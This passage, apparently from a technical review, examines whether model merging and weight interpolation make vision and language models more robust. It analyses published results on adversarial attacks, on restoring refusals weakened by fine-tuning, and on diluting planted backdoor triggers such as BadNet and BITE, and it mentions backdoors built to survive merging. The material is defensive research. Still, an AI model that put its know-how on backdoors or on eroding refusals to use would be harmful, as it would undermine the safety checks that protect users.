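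Interpolation is also less certain to help when the original model performs poorly, though it still can. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), adding WiSE-FT improved every method on DomainNet, which covers styles such as sketches and paintings, but not on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that CLIP classifies poorly without fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain on iWildCam, from 39.9 to 46.1 on a score that weights all species equally, though with a larger CLIP model.

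Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also propose a substitute for soups that needs less compute. During a single fine-tuning run, their method trains a small random subset of the weights while holding the rest at a moving average of earlier weights, then repeats this with a new subset. It did better than soups on their five benchmarks.

Other researchers change the fine-tuning itself. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP using its original task of matching images with captions. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DiVE, which aims to preserve the relations between CLIP's embeddings. The last column of the table shows the average over datasets unrelated to the fine-tuning.

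| Method | ImageNet | Shifted variants | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP, mixed with original weights | 82.5% | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| DiVE, mixed with original weights | 82.6% | 63.5% | 64.6% |

Interpolation thus helps less when fine-tuning is better, but it still helps a little. WiSE-FT remains a standard comparison in work from 2026, such as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*.

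### The same models under attack

Chopra and colleagues also attacked their models with one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The original CLIP, the ordinary fine-tuned model and the WiSE-FT mixture all scored 0.00% on ImageNet, and WiSE-FT also scored 0.00% on all the ImageNet variants and the eight other datasets. Without an attack, WiSE-FT scored 32.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered images that some researchers call "natural adversarial" examples. This was ten points more than ordinary fine-tuning.

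The endpoints had almost no adversarial robustness to combine. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which introduced PMG-AFT, tested the original CLIP against perturbations limited to only 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy across datasets was 17.38% under ten-step PGD and 1.74% under the full AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues' mixtures withstood attacks because they included adversarially trained networks.

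Scores of zero can't show whether mixing makes a small difference. WiSE-FT might slightly increase the perturbation needed to fool the model, and measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image would test this. But any such gain is too small to protect a model at the usual perturbation limits.

Training on attacked images had a much larger effect. Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, combines this training with small harmful changes to the weights and a loss term that keeps embeddings stable. It reached 74.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 25.4% under attack. Its average accuracy on three ImageNet variants was 54.4%, less than two points below WiSE-FT's.

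## Merged language models under attack

People merge language models mainly to combine skills, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems, without further training. Some researchers report that merging also makes these models harder to mislead. There is good evidence that averaging weakens a harmful behaviour that only one of the models has, and some evidence that mixing a fine-tuned model with its original version makes it refuse harmful requests again. The evidence that merging makes a language model respond more smoothly is much weaker.

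### Adding changes to a shared base

The models in these experiments are separately fine-tuned copies of one base model, so their units usually need no alignment. The simplest method is a plain average of the copies' weights. Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, define a model's task vector as its weights minus those of the base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base. The merged model is

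θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose a weight is 2 in the base model, 2.6 in a mathematics model and 1.9 in a coding model, so the changes are +0.6 and −0.1. With both scales at 1, the merged weight is 2.5. With both at 0.5, it is 2.25, the average of the mathematics and coding weights. Whenever the scales add to 1, the base weights cancel out and task arithmetic is the same as weight interpolation.

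TIES, short for "Trim, Elect Sign and Merge", deals with changes that pull a weight in opposite directions:

1. Set all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, find the dominant sign among the remaining changes.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, multiply the result by a scale and add it to the base.

If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, the positive changes outweigh the negative one, so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets 0.35. A plain average of all three gives about 0.07.

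These methods aim to preserve skills, and they don't seem to create robustness when one of the models lacks it. *Tug-of-War No More* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merges task vectors in vision-language models to balance clean accuracy against robustness, and reports that simple merging gives a nearly linear trade-off. For example, if one model had 80% clean and 0% robust accuracy and another had 60% and 40%, a halfway mixture would have about 70% and 20%. If merging itself made models more robust, the mixtures should do better than a linear trade-off. Dong and colleagues attribute this result to treating all weights equally, including those on which the two goals conflict.

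### Drawing the mixing ratio at random

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *Mixup Model Merge*, claim that merging two language models in a randomly drawn ratio makes them more robust. They used three 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Llama 2: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics, and a version of Code Alpaca for programming. They merged these in pairs, drawing the ratio λ from a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(α, α). With α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A smaller α favours values near 0 and 1, and a larger α favours values near 0.5. They chose α from seven values between 0.2 and 5, so the method amounts to a small random search for a good ratio.

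The attacks change the wording of the prompt. DeepWordBug alters characters, BERTAttack replaces words with similar ones, and StressTest appends irrelevant sentences. For the first two, Zhou and colleagues picked the three words to attack at random, which makes the attacks weaker than if they had searched for the most damaging positions. The models had to judge whether sentences were positive or negative (the SST2 dataset) and whether they were grammatical (CoLA). Zhou and colleagues measured robustness by the relative drop, which is the share of its clean score that a model loses under attack.

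The table gives StressTest results for ordinary task arithmetic and task arithmetic with a random ratio. SST2 scores are accuracies, and CoLA scores are, according to the paper, correlations with the correct labels. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Merged pair and dataset | Ordinary: clean | Attacked | Drop | Random ratio: clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, SST2 | 57.7 | 35.2 | 39.0% | 86.2 | 55.4 | 35.8% |
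| Mathematics and code, CoLA | 45.5 | 0.7 | 98.5% | 71.7 | 67.1 | 6.4% |
| Instructions and mathematics, SST2 | 92.8 | 65.8 | 29.1% | 91.3 | 59.8 | 34.6% |
| Instructions and mathematics, CoLA | 79.2 | 72.2 | 8.8% | 80.5 | 76.9 | 4.5% |
| Instructions and code, SST2 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 38.0% | 73.2 | 67.6 | 7.7% |
| Instructions and code, CoLA | 74.2 | 39.0 | 47.4% | 74.8 | 51.1 | 31.7% |

The random ratio reduced the drop in five of these six cases, with the largest reduction for mathematics and code on CoLA. It reduced the drop in four of six cases under BERTAttack and two of six under DeepWordBug. The improvement for mathematics and code on CoLA was specific to StressTest, as the same pair's drop on CoLA rose from 13.5% to 17.3% under BERTAttack.

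Zhou and colleagues compare two ways of merging models but include no unmerged models, so their results can't show whether a merged model is more robust than the models that went into it.

The two methods differ in the total scale of the task vectors as well as their ratio. Ordinary task arithmetic gave both task vectors the same scale, chosen between 0.5 and 1, so the scales added up to between 1 and 2. In the random version they always added up to 1, which makes it plain interpolation. Any improvement could therefore come from smaller total changes to the base model.

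Two of the three pairs may have hardly been mixed. In the tests of ordinary skills, the drawn ratios gave the mathematics model a share of 0.98 and the instruction model 0.99 when each was merged with the coding model. If Zhou and colleagues attacked models with the same ratios, the improvement for those pairs came from nearly undoing the merge. Only the merge of the instruction and mathematics models had a substantial share of both, at 0.34 and 0.66. For that pair, clean scores hardly changed, and the drop under attack shrank in all three comparisons on CoLA but grew in two of three on SST2.

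With instructions and code, clean accuracy on SST2 rose from 10.6% to 73.2%. Guessing between two labels should get about half right, so the model that scored 10.6% was probably failing to give a valid label most of the time. Its relative drop is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists attacks. The model that scored 73.2% was still fragile, and its accuracy fell to 1.7% under DeepWordBug.

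Clean scores are measured without any attack, but they also vary between the tables for different attacks. With the random ratio, the mathematics and code pair scored 86.2% on clean SST2 prompts in the StressTest comparison and 78.2% in the other two. With ordinary task arithmetic, the pair's clean score on CoLA was 72.9 in one comparison and 45.5 in the others. Something besides the attack must have varied, and it changed the scores by more than many of the differences in robustness.

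The method did better on newer tasks from LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions. It improved all nine combinations of model pair and merging method, by 0.6 to 14 percentage points. A well-chosen ratio seems to help with unfamiliar tasks, but this isn't evidence that it helps models resist attacks.

### The argument about smoother boundaries

Zhou and colleagues argue that blending weights encourages a model to learn smoother decision boundaries, much as mixup does by training a network on blends of training examples. But mixup changes what a network learns because the network trains on the blended examples, whereas the merged model isn't trained after its weights are mixed. Choosing λ at random can't smooth the result either, because each merged model uses a single value of λ and would be identical if someone had chosen that value by hand.

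The "boundaries" in the argument are also those between tasks, such as mathematics and programming, whereas an attack on a sentiment classifier has to cross the boundary between "positive" and "negative". Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the smoothness of either kind, and a later version of the paper relies instead on the idea that the models lie in a shared low-loss region. That could explain why interpolation preserves their skills, but a low loss on ordinary prompts doesn't imply robustness to altered ones.

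One could measure smoothness directly. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, so one can compute how fast the gap between its scores for two answers changes as those numbers change. Dividing the gap by that rate gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary, as it does for images. The comparison should include both unmerged models and merged models at several fixed values of λ.

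### Recovering refusals of harmful requests

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests as part of safety alignment. Fine-tuning such a model on a new task often weakens its refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) applies the WiSE-FT method to this problem by interpolating between the weights of the aligned model and its fine-tuned copy, where λ is again the copy's share. This reduced the loss of safety while preserving performance on the new task and required no additional data.

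A hypothetical example shows how one mixture can both refuse harmful requests and perform the new task. Suppose the aligned model favours refusing a harmful request by a margin of 4, while the fine-tuned model favours answering it by 1. On a question from the new task, the aligned model favours a wrong answer by 1, and the fine-tuned model favours the right one by 3. If the margins change linearly with λ, they take the following values:

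| λ | Margin for refusing | Margin for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every mixture with λ between 0.25 and 0.8 refuses the harmful request and answers the question correctly. This range disappears if fine-tuning damages refusals badly enough. If the fine-tuned model's margin for answering the harmful request were 12 instead of 1, the margin for refusing would reach zero at λ = 0.25, which is where the margin for answering the question correctly becomes positive.

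The mixture in this example is also easier to manipulate than the original aligned model. At λ = 0.5 its margin for refusing is 1.5 instead of 4, so a jailbreak (a request worded to get around refusals) needs to reduce the margin by less. Recovering refusals of plainly worded requests is useful, but it doesn't show that interpolation protects against jailbreaks. Testing for that protection would require searching for jailbreaks separately against the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and several mixtures.

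Merging different aligned models has less predictable effects. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025) cites a finding by Hammoud and colleagues that indiscriminate merging can compromise safety alignment. But when Li and colleagues merged pairs of unmodified models and gave the merged models 520 harmful requests, the share that produced harmful answers changed little, as the table shows.

| Model family | First model | Second model | Merged model |
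|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

The merged model was the safest of the three for Llama 2 and the least safe for Llama 3, but the differences were only a few requests. Li and colleagues also show that merging models that look safe individually can produce an unsafe one, so a merged model needs its own safety tests.

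Merging can be a reasonable way to align a model in the first place. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang et al., 2025) compared merging with training on mixed data as ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Its merging method did 2 to 5% better than mixing data and 1 to 3% better than earlier merging methods. The improvement is in balancing these goals, and it doesn't depend on merging having a smoothing effect.

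### Diluting a backdoor

The clearest security benefit comes from averaging a model that contains a backdoor with models that don't share it. This requires no clean data or further training, unlike the repairs along trained paths. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it mainly on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers altered 20% of the training examples so that a trigger made the model answer "negative".

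Five models were each trained with a different kind of trigger. BadNet inserts rare strings of letters, and InsertSent adds a fixed sentence. Syntactic rewrites the review with an unusual sentence structure, and LWS replaces words with synonyms. BITE adds several words that the altered training data links to the target label. The table shows how often each trigger succeeded after plain averaging.

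| Models averaged | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| Backdoored model and one clean model | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| All five and one clean model | 12.7% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| Clean model alone | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

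The clean model has no backdoor, so its row shows how often it makes ordinary mistakes on the altered reviews, which makes it a better baseline than zero. BITE's 47.5%, for example, is high, but only about six points above the clean model's rate. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 93% for all the averaged models.

Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one of them with a clean model, because each trigger then came from only one model in five. Arora and colleagues explain that the backdoor becomes a minority influence. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose every model favours the correct label by 2, and the trigger shifts the backdoored model's scores by 6 towards the wrong one. If scores change in proportion to the weights, an average of n models, only one of which has the backdoor, favours the correct label by

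2 − 6/n

This value is −1 for two models, so the backdoor still works. It rises to 0 for three models and 0.5 for four, at which point the backdoor fails. Diluting a stronger backdoor requires merging in more of the other models.

The weaker results fit this account. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes and its clean partner for only three, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time, more often than in the other combinations. The defence is also unreliable with only one partner. Averaging with a single clean model trained on IMDB film reviews left the attack's success rates between 64.3% and 99.5%. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced them to between 5.1% and 42.9%.

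The merging method made little difference. The average attack success rate over the five triggers was 23.1% with plain averaging and 22.8% with TIES. When the clean partners came from other datasets, TIES did worse than plain averaging. The way TIES resolves sign conflicts therefore doesn't seem to be what removes a backdoor.

The effect also appears in larger models. Merging reduced BadNet's success rate on film reviews to 7.0% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Mistral, using models with seven billion parameters. In another test, the trigger made a language model produce a malicious piece of text 98.5% of the time, and averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the merged model scored 55.5%, compared with 50.0% for the backdoored model and 61.8% for the clean one. Someone who already had a trustworthy clean model would do better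 to use it alone, unless the suspect model had a skill worth keeping.

Attackers have since designed backdoors that persist through merging. Li and colleagues describe two such attacks, BadMerging on vision models and Merge Hijacking on language models. Arora and colleagues' results therefore apply to backdoors whose makers didn't expect a merge.

### Dilution and smoothing

Smoothing should reduce a model's response to small changes in its input in general, including ones that nobody planted. Diluting a backdoor may look like smoothing because it makes the model less sensitive to one particular change, but its effect depends on how many of the models have the harmful behaviour. If all of them had the same backdoor, each would contribute the same shift of 6 in the example above, and averaging would leave it at 6. Dilution would also weaken a useful skill that only one model had.

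Arora and colleagues tested the triggers planted before merging, so their results are evidence of dilution. Testing for smoothing would require searching for new harmful changes to the input, separately for the merged model and each clean contributor. If the merged model needed larger changes than the clean contributors did, dilution of the planted backdoor couldn't explain the difference.

If each model had picked up different weaknesses in training, averaging would weaken all of them, so dilution could still produce something like general smoothing. But copies of one base model also inherit its weaknesses. Their plain average is the base plus the average of their changes, so a flaw in the base stays at full strength unless fine-tuning corrected it. This fits the CLIP result, where mixing in an ordinary fine-tuned copy added no measurable adversarial robustness.
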